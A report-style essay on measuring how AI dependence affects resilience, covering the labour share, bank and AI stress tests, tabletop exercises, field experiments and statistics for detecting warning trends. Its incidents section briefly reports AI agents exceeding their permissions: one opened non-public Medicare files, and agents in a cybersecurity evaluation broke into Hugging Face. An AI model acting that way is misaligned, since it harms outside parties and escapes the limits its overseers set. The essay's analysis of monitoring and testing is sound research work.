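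This is the most direct estimate available, but it mostly covers AI from before chatbots. A patent shows where a firm invented something, but its customers may use the invention elsewhere. The comparison between regions also misses any change in wages common to all of Europe.

*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) found that US productivity grew faster in industries that had adopted more AI, but that AI adoption explained little of the national pickup in productivity growth since late 2022. If so, AI's effect on the labour share through productivity has probably been small so far.

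The loss of jobs among young workers in exposed occupations would not change the labour share much, even if AI caused all of it. If those workers would otherwise earn, for illustration, 2% of all pay, losing 19% of their jobs would lower a labour share of 53% by only 0.2 points, assuming output stayed the same. The two lines of research also differ on how AI affects workers. Minniti and colleagues attribute the falls for medium- and high-skilled workers mainly to lower wages, whereas the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that adjustment in the United States has appeared mainly in employment rather than base pay.

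### Evidence that would support an AI effect

A further fall in the national labour share would be weak evidence of an AI effect, because the explanations offered for earlier falls could also account for it. A more specific pattern would be much harder to explain without AI.

| Where to look | Supports an AI effect | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | The share falls after firms adopt AI, and by more than in past business cycles | The fall began before adoption, or reverses when inflation slows |
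| Industries | The share falls most where firms use AI most | It falls equally among builders and software companies |
| Firms | Pay falls relative to output inside adopting firms, compared with similar firms | Adopters already paid out a smaller share and have merely grown |
| Occupations | Less of a firm's income goes to people whose tasks AI can do | All occupations lose equally |
| Countries | The share falls in countries that use AI heavily but have different tariffs and tax rules | It falls only where duties or tax rules changed |
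| Definitions | The fall remains after removing duties and depreciation | It appears only in the gross figure |

The row on firms needs care because an adopter's labour share can fall even as the firm hires more people. Anders Humlum found this among Danish firms that bought robots, where wage bills grew but sales grew faster. A researcher who looked only for job losses would have missed the fall in those firms' labour share.

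Finding the whole pattern would establish that AI had lowered the labour share in the places that used it most. The national effect would still depend on how wages and the number of new tasks responded, which can take decades. Grossman and Oberfield think some forces stabilise the share, because it held steady through more than a century of upheaval in individual industries. For example, rising labour costs encourage inventors to find ways of saving labour, and high pay for skilled work encourages people to stay in school longer. They acknowledge that nobody has firmly established which forces were responsible, so past stability is only moderate reassurance about AI.

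### Whether a lower share means less resilience

The labour share is an awkward indicator of resilience because it often improves as a crisis begins. It rose sharply at the start of the pandemic, as it did in recessions before 2000, according to Liberty Street Economics. If a recession cuts output from 100 to 90 but employers cut total pay only from 55 to 53, the labour share rises from 55% to 59%. Workers are poorer, and their employers have less money to keep them on.

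Pay can also rise while the share falls. If the share drops from 60% to 54%, workers as a group earn more than before as long as output grows by more than 11%. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, when the American share reached its record low, real hourly pay rose by 1.0%. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates that the falling share accounted for 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because automation raised output by more than it reduced workers' share. The estimate comes from a model that assumes competitive markets. If market power caused much of the fall, workers would have received a smaller share without the extra output.

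*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) describes how a falling labour share could do harm. Owners of capital spend less of each extra dollar than workers do, so moving income from workers to owners could reduce demand for what businesses sell. It notes that money in the United States changed hands 36% less often in 2025 than in 1997. This drop is consistent with the mechanism but is weak evidence for it, because interest rates and banking also changed, and most of the period came before generative AI.

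Whether a lower labour share leaves households more fragile depends mostly on who owns the capital. Suppose one family earns $4,000 a month from work, while another earns $3,200 and receives $800 from a national investment fund. The second family has the lower labour share, but if both families lose their jobs, it still receives $800 a month while the first has no income. If the $800 went to a few wealthy shareholders instead, the second family would have less to save while working and no income after losing its jobs. Taxes and benefits can protect households in the same way, provided the government can collect enough from profits to replace the tax revenue it loses on wages.

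The labour share also doesn't measure how labour income is distributed among workers. A chief executive's salary and a cleaner's both count as labour income, so the share can hold steady while most employees' pay falls. Researchers should therefore treat a fall in the share as a prompt to check household savings and tax revenue directly.

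## Stress tests and simulated shocks

Indices, time series and natural experiments depend on records of past events. If an institution has had no serious shock since it adopted AI, its records don't include the most important figure, which is its performance with AI during a shock, Y(1,1). Researchers can estimate that figure by simulating a shock. A stress test is a deliberate trial, on paper or in operation, of how an institution would perform under a specified shock.

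Some stress tests are calculations that a few analysts can do, while others involve switching off a system that people are using. More realistic tests usually give better evidence, but they cost more and can do more harm.

| Method | What happens | What it can measure | Cost and main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation on balance sheets | Analysts apply the shock to an institution's accounts | Whether its reserves would cover the losses | Cheap; depends on a model of the losses |
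| Tabletop game | People in a room decide what they would do | Whether they know who decides what, and how long they take | A few hours of senior staff's time; nobody carries out the decisions |
| Unannounced drill | Staff switch to their fallback and handle simulated cases | How fast and how accurately they work | Lost working days; staff know the emergency isn't real |
| Live test | Testers attack or switch off a system in use | How the whole institution performs, including its suppliers | Real customers may suffer |

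A tabletop game might show that nobody at a hospital knows who can order a return to paper records, but only a drill or a live test would show whether the staff could still use them.

### How a bank stress test works

Bank stress tests are mostly calculations about a bank's capital, which is the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

The supervisor writes a scenario, such as two years of deep recession. A loss model then estimates each bank's losses in that scenario, for example by predicting how many borrowers would default if unemployment reached 10%. The supervisor subtracts the losses from each bank's capital and compares the remainder with a threshold. It then publishes the results, and a bank below the threshold usually has to raise more capital.

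Suppose a bank has €100 billion of loans and €9 billion of capital. In the scenario, it loses 5% of its loans but earns €1.5 billion from the rest of its business, which leaves it with €5.5 billion of capital. If the threshold is €6 billion, it fails by €0.5 billion. If the model had predicted a loss of 4%, the bank would have passed by €0.5 billion.

The same steps would work for a hospital that loses its AI scheduling system for a week, with untreated patients as the losses and spare staff as the capital. But the loss model would be much weaker, because banks have decades of records on defaults in recessions, while few hospitals have any record of losing an AI system they had relied on for years. Hospitals could run drills to collect the missing data.

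### Why one bank test succeeded and another failed

In early 2009, American supervisors tested the country's 19 largest bank holding companies to find out how much capital they needed to keep lending even if the recession became worse than expected (Federal Reserve, 2009). The firms held two thirds of the banking system's assets, and more than 150 specialists worked on the test from late February to early May (Bernanke, *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, 2009). *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Federal Reserve, 2009) reported that ten of the firms were short of capital by a total of about $75 billion. By November, those ten had increased their common equity by more than $77 billion, according to a Federal Reserve follow-up, which also credits the test with helping to restore public confidence.

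The following year, the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) coordinated a test of 91 banks and published the results on 23 July in *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010). Only seven banks failed, with a total shortfall of €3.5 billion, although analysts had estimated that it could be as high as €90 billion, according to The Irish Times' *AIB and Bank of Ireland pass EU-wide stress tests*. Four months later, AIB and Bank of Ireland, which had both passed, were waiting for bailouts from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Irish case casts doubt on EU bank's stress test* (2010).

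Allied Irish Banks (AIB) had passed the stress test by €352 million, according to The Irish Times. But The Irish Times' *Bank of Ireland and AIB make the cut* explains that this result assumed AIB would raise €7.4 billion, as the Irish regulator had already told it to. If AIB had raised 5% less, it would have failed. According to CEBS, the test assessed whether banks could absorb losses from credit and market shocks. It did not simulate depositors and lenders withdrawing their money, as they did from Irish banks that autumn.

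The two tests also gave supervisors different incentives. In Europe, each national supervisor tested its own banks and confirmed their results, though experts from other countries reviewed them, according to CEBS. Such a supervisor has little reason to look hard for a shortfall that its own government might have to cover. In the United States, three federal agencies assessed all 19 firms together. The Treasury had also promised to supply any capital the firms could not raise from investors, so supervisors could publish a large shortfall with less risk of panic.

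Similar mistakes would be easy to make in a test of dependence on AI. A hospital should not get credit for a backup system it plans to buy next year, and someone other than its managers should run the test. It would also help to agree beforehand on who will pay to fix any problems the test reveals.

The American test is better evidence that stress tests can strengthen banks than that they can measure banks' strength. The ten firms raised the money, so nobody could observe how they would have fared without it. The Treasury's promise could also have hidden any weakness the test missed.

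### Financial stress tests that include AI

In January 2026, the British Parliament's Treasury Committee called on regulators to test how the financial sector would cope with AI-driven shocks (Gerace, 2026, *BOE, FCA must stress-test AI risks to financial system, lawmakers say*). The Bank of England replied in April that such tests were valuable and that it was working to add AI scenarios to its cyber and operational testing (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). It was also developing simulations to find out when AI trading agents would herd, meaning they would all buy or sell at once and make a market panic worse.

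By late November 2026, the Bank of England had completed, begun or planned several relevant exercises. The table draws on the Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) and Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

| Exercise | Simulated shock | Status |
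|---|---|---|
| Industry-wide simulation | Disruption at a global cloud provider | Held in October 2026 |
| Exercise for financial authorities | Several incidents involving frontier AI at once | Planned for December 2026 |
| System-wide test of private markets | Deep global recession, including a fall in AI valuations | Ends in 2027 |
| Operational stress test, 2026 | Disruption at a cloud provider | Findings due in summer 2027 |
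| Operational stress test, 2027 | Includes a frontier AI scenario | Planned |

AI was also one of the options for the Bank's next system-wide test, but in October it had not decided, according to Claims Journal.

Most of these exercises concern resilience to AI, because the shock is an AI-enabled attack or a fall in AI share prices. The cloud scenarios come closest to testing dependence on AI, since many AI services run in the same data centres as banks' other software. But none of the exercises compares banks that use AI heavily with similar banks that do not.

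The Bank of England's operational stress tests will not show a trend in resilience, because banks take part voluntarily and in rotation, and the scenario changes each time. The 2022 test simulated corrupted data in a retail payment system, and the 2024 test simulated disruption to wholesale services. If banks recovered faster in 2028 than in 2026, the reason could be different banks or an easier scenario. Varying the banks and scenarios is a sensible way to find many kinds of weakness, but the Bank would have to repeat at least one scenario with the same banks to measure change.

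Other regulators have mostly asked questions. American supervisors want to know how banks would shut down autonomous AI systems, and the European Central Bank is pressing banks for better recovery plans, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). A bank can answer such questions with a document, whereas in a drill supervisors could time the shutdown and count the payments staff processed by hand afterwards.

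### Role play and what came true

RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes seven two-hour tabletop games, played between June 2025 and April 2026, that explored unrest over AI. The players, who included former federal officials, academics, law students and RAND researchers, acted as the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. In the scenario, China ran an influence campaign that exploited anger about AI safety and jobs lost to AI, then physically attacked AI infrastructure.

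The players struggled to identify who was responsible in time to respond. They thought the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might be too weak, and that state officials might have to act first without clear communication from federal agencies. They also concluded that the campaign worked because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because its messages were convincing.

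The findings about procedure deserve some weight, because former officials know how slowly agencies share information. The conclusion about public distrust is much weaker, because the players were not observing a real public. All seven games also used the same scenario, so any unrealistic assumption in it would affect every result. RAND describes no comparison game in which China exploited a grievance unrelated to AI, so we can't tell how much AI added to the difficulty. Running both versions and measuring how long each group took to identify the attacker would give a rough estimate.

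We can check some exercises against a real shock that followed, such as the COVID-19 pandemic. In October 2016, British officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. They concluded that the country's plans and capacity were insufficient for a severe pandemic, and doubted that social care could support patients whom hospitals discharged early to free beds. In 2019, an American exercise called Crimson Contagion simulated an influenza virus that spread from China. It revealed confusion over which federal agency was in charge, and shortages of masks and other supplies that American factories could not quickly make.

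Much of this came true in 2020. British hospitals discharged patients early while care homes struggled with outbreaks, and American states competed for masks. Crimson Contagion was a better guide to these problems than the United States' first-place ranking in the Global Health Security Index, because officials in the exercise had to try to use capacities that the index credited the country with having.

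The scenarios in both exercises also left out a great deal. Both assumed influenza, and Cygnus began several weeks into the outbreak, so officials did not practise containing a new virus through mass testing and contact tracing. The UK's public inquiry into COVID-19 later concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Similarly, a test of AI dependence that simulated only a cloud outage would not show how staff would cope with an AI system that kept running but gave wrong answers.

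### Letters to American legislators

Field experiments apply a small shock to institutions that don't know they are taking part. In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether AI-written letters could pass as letters from the public. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control and taxes. Kreps and Kriner used these letters to train GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, to write more. They then sent the students' letters and GPT-3's to more than 7,000 state legislators.

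Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* reports that legislators answered 17.3% of the human letters and 15.4% of the AI letters. Kreps and Kriner write in a Brookings article that the response rates did not differ on three of the six issues. So legislators' offices were poor at filtering out machine-written letters even in 2020, and today's models write far better than GPT-3.

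The experiment measured whether offices could recognise AI text. Each legislator received only four or five letters, so it did not show whether offices could withstand a large volume of them. To test resilience, researchers would have to increase the number of AI letters and record when replies to real constituents began to slow or stop.

Legislators could also do damage by overreacting, for example by ignoring real people because they suspect that most of their email comes from machines. Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025), in *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, set out to study indirect effects of this kind, including what happens when people know that a letter may be AI-written.

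### Real incidents as unplanned tests

Real incidents have an advantage over most tests because nobody has rehearsed for them. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was told on 10 September, 84 days later.

Those 84 days measure detection time, but they also include the time someone took to report the access after discovering it. If no Australian official had noticed before 10 September, the government's own detection time was at least 84 days and might have been much longer. To establish a trend, researchers would need detection times for similar intrusions, by people as well as by AI agents, over several years.

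Average detection times can mislead because they leave out intrusions that nobody has found. Suppose ten agents enter government systems, and officials find five after ten days and never find the rest. The published average would be ten days, although half of the intrusions went unnoticed. Testers can avoid this problem by making harmless intrusions themselves and counting how many the officials find within a fixed period.

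Another incident in June 2026 tested what happens when AI is suddenly withdrawn. An American export-control order covering two advanced models led their provider to suspend access, cutting off users in Europe, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*. The provider restored one model weeks later, while access to the other remained limited to organisations the American government had vetted.

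Nearly nine in ten large euro area banks use generative AI, so researchers could use their records from those weeks to compare banks that had relied on the suspended models with similar banks that used others. They could measure how far each group's output fell and how long it took to recover. Regulators already learn from incidents less formally. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the Bank of England had cited recent outages at Microsoft and Google as evidence that financial firms should not depend on a single provider.

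### A test to repeat every year

To estimate how much resilience is lost because of AI, researchers need to apply the same shock to comparable teams with and without it. Suppose a benefits office has 40 caseworkers. A year before the first test, its managers randomly assign 20 of them to use AI in the same way as the rest of the agency, and 20 to use conventional software. They start a year early because caseworkers who lost their AI on the morning of the test would be out of practice at working without it.

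Testers then give both teams simulated claims, first on an ordinary day and later during an unannounced shock. In the shock, a cyberattack cuts off the internet while a flood brings a rush of new claims. The testers wrote the claims and know the right answers, so they can count correct decisions, not just completed ones.

| Correct decisions a day | Ordinary day | Simulated shock | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
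| Year 1, without AI | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Year 1, with AI | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Year 2, without AI | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Year 2, with AI | 110 | 50 | 60 |

The loss attributable to AI is 30 − 15 = 15 decisions a day in the first year and 60 − 20 = 40 in the second, a rise of 25. If the office had tested only the team with AI, it would have seen the drop grow by 30 and might have attributed all of that increase to AI. The team with AI still makes more correct decisions during the shock than the other team, so the office should also report how many correct decisions each team makes during the shock.

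Twenty people in each team may be too few. If the drop for individual caseworkers has a standard deviation of 2 decisions a day, and results vary independently, the rise of 25 has a standard error of about 18. For the same rise per person to be twice its standard error, each team would need about 41 people. Several small offices would be better than one large one, because a single good supervisor could affect a whole team's result.

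Another drawback of keeping a team without AI is that it makes 40 fewer correct decisions than the other team on an ordinary day in the first year, or about 10,000 fewer over 250 working days. After several years, the team may no longer represent an office that never adopted AI, since new recruits will have used AI at school and in other jobs. The earliest comparisons will therefore be the most reliable, which is a reason to start before AI use becomes universal.

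Staff will also get better at the test. Testers can limit this by preparing several equally difficult scenarios and choosing one at random each year. They should also test some offices for the first time each year. If caseworkers in those offices lose 30 decisions during the shock, while similar caseworkers who have taken the test before lose 20, practice probably accounts for the difference of about 10. The practised offices really are more resilient, but their results would overstate the resilience of the whole agency.

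Even a well-designed drill is artificial. A one-day test can't show whether staff would be exhausted after two weeks, and neighbouring offices are still available to help, which they might not be in a real crisis. Artificial conditions can also make tests of attackers' abilities hard to interpret. In July 2026, the Bank of England noted that AISI's simulated company networks had no active defenders, so AI models' success against them did not prove that the models could reliably attack well-defended targets. That same month, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One break-in does not prove that the agents can do this reliably, but it is much stronger evidence of their real-world abilities than success in a simulation.

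### When a test does harm

The Hugging Face attack is also an example of a test that harmed someone outside it. Tests of backup systems carry a similar risk. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 while operators were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could briefly power the cooling pumps in a power cut. The danger is greater when a hospital switches off a system in use than when an office tests its staff with simulated claims.

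A test can also damage confidence, which is part of resilience. Prosser's *The stress tests that meant nothing* called the 2010 European test counter-productive because two banks that had passed then needed rescue, which cast doubt on all the other results. Publishing an accurate failing result can also start a bank run or show attackers which hospital to target. Supervisors can limit this harm by giving an institution a fixed period to repair a serious weakness before they publish the details.

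Such experiments also burden the offices they deceive. If the experiment sent 32,398 messages, as *Probably needs to be a law* (2023) reports in The Inter-Mountain, then at the response rates that Kreps and Kriner found, legislators' offices wrote at least 5,000 or so replies to constituents who did not exist. The column, based on a West Virginia legislator's account, wrongly attributes all the letters to AI. Researchers who repeat the experiment could ask legislatures for permission in advance, without revealing the dates, and tell every office afterwards which letters were fake.

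## Deciding whether a warning can come in time

A warning is useful only if people can still act on it. After a decline begins, harm accumulates before anyone measures it. Researchers then collect readings until they can tell a trend from noise, experts argue about the cause, and the response takes time to work.

Suppose a country's resilience, measured on a 100-point scale, starts to fall by 0.5 points a year and keeps falling until a response stops it. The 11 years in the second row come from a calculation below, and the other figures are invented.

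| Stage | Years | Points lost by the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Harm accumulates before anyone measures it | 2 | 1 |
| Researchers collect readings until a trend stands out | 11 | 6.5 |
| Statisticians check and publish the figures | 1 | 7 |
| Experts agree on a cause | 6 | 10 |
| The response takes effect | 4 | 12 |

Nobody knows how far the country could fall before it reached a threshold. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20 points below the starting level, the response has a 40% chance of coming in time. If the government acted without waiting for agreement on the cause, the fall would stop at 9 points and the chance would rise to 55%. If the response also took one year instead of four, the chance would be about 63%. These percentages depend heavily on the assumed range. If there is no threshold, a late response takes more resources but can still repair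 the damage.

### How long a trend takes to show

To look for a trend, researchers can fit a straight line to n equally spaced readings. If the noise is independent from one reading to the next and has a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the line's slope is

σ / √(n(n² − 1)/12)

For an 80% chance of detecting a decline at the 5% significance level, the decline per reading has to be about 2.8 times this standard error. If the decline is 0.5 points a year and σ is 2 points, the ratio is 2.6 with 11 annual readings and 3.0 with 12, so researchers need about 12. Those 12 readings span 11 years, in which the country loses 5.5 points. If the readings are monthly and their noise is still independent with the same σ, researchers need about 60, which takes five years.

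Researchers can detect a faster decline sooner, but it does more damage before they detect it. If a country loses 1 point a year, researchers need only 8 annual readings to detect the decline, but the country has lost 7 points by the eighth.

In practice, noise is often correlated over time. If a scandal pushes public trust below its trend in March, trust will probably still be low in April. The table shows roughly how long researchers need, from the first reading to the last, if part of each deviation carries over to the next reading.

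| How long deviations last | Annual readings | Monthly readings |
|---|---|---|
| They are gone by the next reading | 11 years | 5 years |
| Half remains after a month | 11 years | 7 years |
| Half remains after a year | 14 years | 14 years |

In the last row, monthly readings save no time because each mostly repeats the one before. Interviewing more people would reduce sampling error but not real swings in trust.

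Ignoring the correlation also produces false trends. Suppose trust is not declining, half of each deviation remains after a year, and researchers test five years of monthly readings as if the noise were independent. They will find a "significant" trend, up or down, more than half the time.

### Fast and slow responses

In ecology, *Turning back from the brink* (Biggs, Carpenter and Brock, 2009) examines whether warnings of regime shifts, which are large, abrupt and lasting changes in an ecosystem, leave enough time to act. It uses a model of a fishery in which large fish eat smaller ones, and the smaller ones eat the large fish's young. Either kind can come to dominate. Anglers can cause a shift by catching too many large fish, and people who build houses on the shore can cause one by reducing the number of fallen trees in the water, which the young large fish hide among.

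Whether a warning could come in time depended on how quickly people could reverse the cause. According to Environmental Research Web's *Spotting early warnings of ecosystem collapse* (2009), cutting the catch could still prevent a permanent change 10 years into a shift, but restoring the shoreline had to begin at least 45 years before it. In *Study* (Devitt, 2009), a university news release, Carpenter explains that trees take too long to grow.

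The indicators also gave late warning, rising substantially only once a shift had begun, according to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's research summary *Turning back from the brink* (2010). A warning therefore helps only if managers can change the cause quickly and do so as soon as the indicators rise. Biggs and colleagues suggest that researchers work out critical indicator levels at which managers should act, instead of looking for a change in the indicators. An institution could similarly decide in advance to retrain staff if they completed less than 60% of normal work in a fallback test. It would not have to wait 11 years for a trend, though one bad test could trigger unnecessary training.

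*Indicators of regime shifts in ecological systems* (Contamin and Ellison, 2009) models a lake polluted by phosphorus. Even with rapid, intensive management, an indicator had to give at least 20 years' warning to bring the probability of a regime shift below 5%. The warning time needed grew exponentially as the response became slower. Closing a factory's pipe let the lake recover fairly quickly, but farmland soil went on releasing phosphorus long after farmers had stopped adding more.

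The two models give very different numbers of years, so we can't use either to estimate how much warning a society would need. Real data are also harder to interpret than simulated data, as *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* found for lakes. The importance of a fast response is a more general finding, because the faster a society can respond, the less warning it needs.

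A hospital can stop using an AI scheduling system within a day if its staff can still plan wards by hand. If they have lost the skill, the hospital has to retrain them first. Dependence on AI can therefore slow a response that would otherwise be fast, and managers may not notice unless they test how long the response takes.

### Facebook at American colleges

Agreement on a cause can take longer than any other stage. Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other American colleges at different times before opening to the general public in September 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) treated this staggered rollout as a natural experiment, using the dates on which 775 colleges got Facebook and 17 waves of a national student health survey.

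Using difference-in-differences, they estimate that Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect of losing a job. This is equivalent to the share of students with depression rising from 25% to 27%. The effect grew with time on the platform, at least over the first two and a half years.

The study came out 16 years after the rollout ended. By 2021, 4.3 billion people had social media accounts, and the US Senate had held a hearing on the possible harm to mental health. The students had answered the surveys in the years around the rollout, so most of the delay came after the data existed. The comparison was possible only because colleges had joined at different times and someone had been surveying students before the colleges joined.

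Even after the study, how much harm social media has done is still disputed. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that Facebook's introduction accounts for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among students over two decades, but only under what they call relatively strong assumptions. They rely on students' own reports and study an early Facebook that lacked many later features. Evidence on other users is mixed. In one study of adolescents, time on social media was associated with better well-being for some, worse for others, and little or no difference for the rest.

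*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) cites that study in arguing that AI safety work neglects harms that build up through repeated use. The paper gives several reasons why such harms are hard to establish. Each conversation may not look dangerous on its own. If someone becomes more isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot use may be a cause of the isolation, a response to it, or both. Averages can hide harm to one group, but searching through many subgroups can produce false findings.

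A similar dispute is already possible over chatbots. Li and colleagues describe a four-week experiment in which researchers assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on the outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse. The researchers didn't randomise the amount of use, so the experiment can't show whether heavier use caused the worse outcomes.

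Li and colleagues propose testing reversible safeguards while stronger evidence develops. For example, an assistant could ask a user to confirm an assumption it had stored about them. More restrictive measures would require stronger evidence. They warn that safeguards can fail, and that looking for harmful patterns may require access to very private conversations.

They use social media to identify mechanisms worth studying, without assuming that AI will have the same effects. That caution is right, partly because people chose social media as a precedent when they already suspected it of harm. Worse mental health among students also differs from a society's reduced ability to recover from a shock. The precedent is better evidence of how long it takes to attribute harm to a technology than of what AI will do.

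### When to act on an alarm

Suppose 5% of 1,000 public agencies are losing the ability to work without AI, and a test detects 80% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the others.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies losing the ability | 40 | 10 |
| Other agencies | 95 | 855 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms are correct, or about 30%. A sceptic can truthfully say that any given alarm is probably false, but an agency may still have good reason to act on it. A simple rule is to act when

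probability that the problem is real × loss that action would avoid > cost of acting

Suppose regular drills and extra trained staff would cost an agency €2 million and avoid a loss of €10 million if the problem is real. After an alarm, the probability that the problem is real is 30%, so the expected benefit is €3 million and the agency should act. Without an alarm, the probability is about 1%, so the expected benefit is about €0.1 million and the agency should not act. Only avoidable loss counts as a benefit, so if the response would come too late, as with the trees in the fishery, even an alarm that is certain to be right does not justify the cost.

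This rule can justify action before the cause is known. Drills help whether staff are out of practice because of AI or because experienced colleagues have retired, but withdrawing the AI helps only if AI is the cause. Suppose there is a 40% chance that it is, and withdrawal would cost €4 million in slower service but avoid the same €10 million loss. The expected benefit is 0.3 × 0.4 × 10 = €1.2 million, which is less than the cost. The agency should therefore start the drills now and find out more before withdrawing the AI.

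Waiting can still be better than acting. Starting the drills now is worth €3 million − €2 million = €1 million on average. If another test next month could show for certain whether the alarm was true, and nothing was lost in the meantime, waiting would be worth 0.3 × (€10 million − €2 million) = €2.4 million, because the agency would avoid paying for drills it didn't need. But if the answer took ten years and only €3 million of the loss was still avoidable by then, waiting would be worth 0.3 × (€3 million − €2 million) = €0.3 million.

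### Warnings that could justify anything

Critics can object that the rule can justify almost any policy if someone imagines a large enough disaster. A one-in-a-million chance of losing €100 trillion would justify spending up to €100 million. The accumulative hypothesis is open to this abuse because it has no date or threshold, so its supporters can treat every calm year as part of the build-up. Opponents of restrictions could use the same rule to support the opposite policy, by arguing that slowing AI carries a tiny chance of leaving a country defenceless against a catastrophic cyberattack.

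This is a good objection to using the rule with invented probabilities. It is weaker against the drills, because their costs and benefits can be checked. In the example, acting on all 135 alarms costs €270 million and avoids losses of €400 million. If the false-alarm rate is 20% instead of 10%, there are 230 alarms, and acting on them costs €460 million to avoid the same €400 million. The agencies could estimate the rate by retesting a sample of those with alarms, and stop if it is too high.

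Nobody can yet estimate a false-alarm rate for warnings about whole societies. Until someone can, such warnings are reasonable grounds for cheap preparations that would also help in floods and ordinary outages, but weak grounds for expensive or irreversible measures. Anyone proposing the spending should state in advance what result would end it. For instance, a government could stop funding extra drills if the agencies flagged by warnings did no worse than others in two unannounced tests.

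### What the Singapore Consensus asks of monitoring

*The International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early action may prove unnecessary or ineffective, while waiting for clear evidence can mean neglecting a risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) responds by calling for early risk assessment and better ways to make information about AI available. This research agenda, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats societal resilience as a separate research area for the first time because growing numbers of incidents show that prevention alone is not enough.

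The agenda asks researchers to develop ways of monitoring several things:

- which AI systems developers use internally, and how far these automate research and safety oversight
- who is using large amounts of computing power, and for what
- how people use AI, including signs of misuse or of harm to vulnerable users
- where AI-generated content and modified models come from
- what autonomous AI agents do, and who is responsible for them

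It also calls for companies and governments to share incident reports, as competing aircraft manufacturers pool accident data. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that determined adversaries can evade most monitoring methods, and that it is hard to be confident about society-wide effects.

Monitoring of this kind could shorten the early delays. The agenda cites research on a ChatGPT discussion forum, where posts about attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported on it. But anyone watching at the time would have had to distinguish this rise from others that didn't lead to a real problem. The harm may also have begun well before journalists reported it, so the rise in posts may have given much less than six months' warning, or none.

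Most of the proposed monitoring covers AI systems, their users and the incidents they cause. The agenda lists institutions' ability to recover from disruptions as a goal but does not specify how to measure it. To estimate how much resilience has been lost because of AI, governments would also need regular records of savings, trained staff and performance in fallback tests. If they collected these records from the agencies whose AI use they monitored, they could check whether fallback performance fell most where AI use grew fastest.
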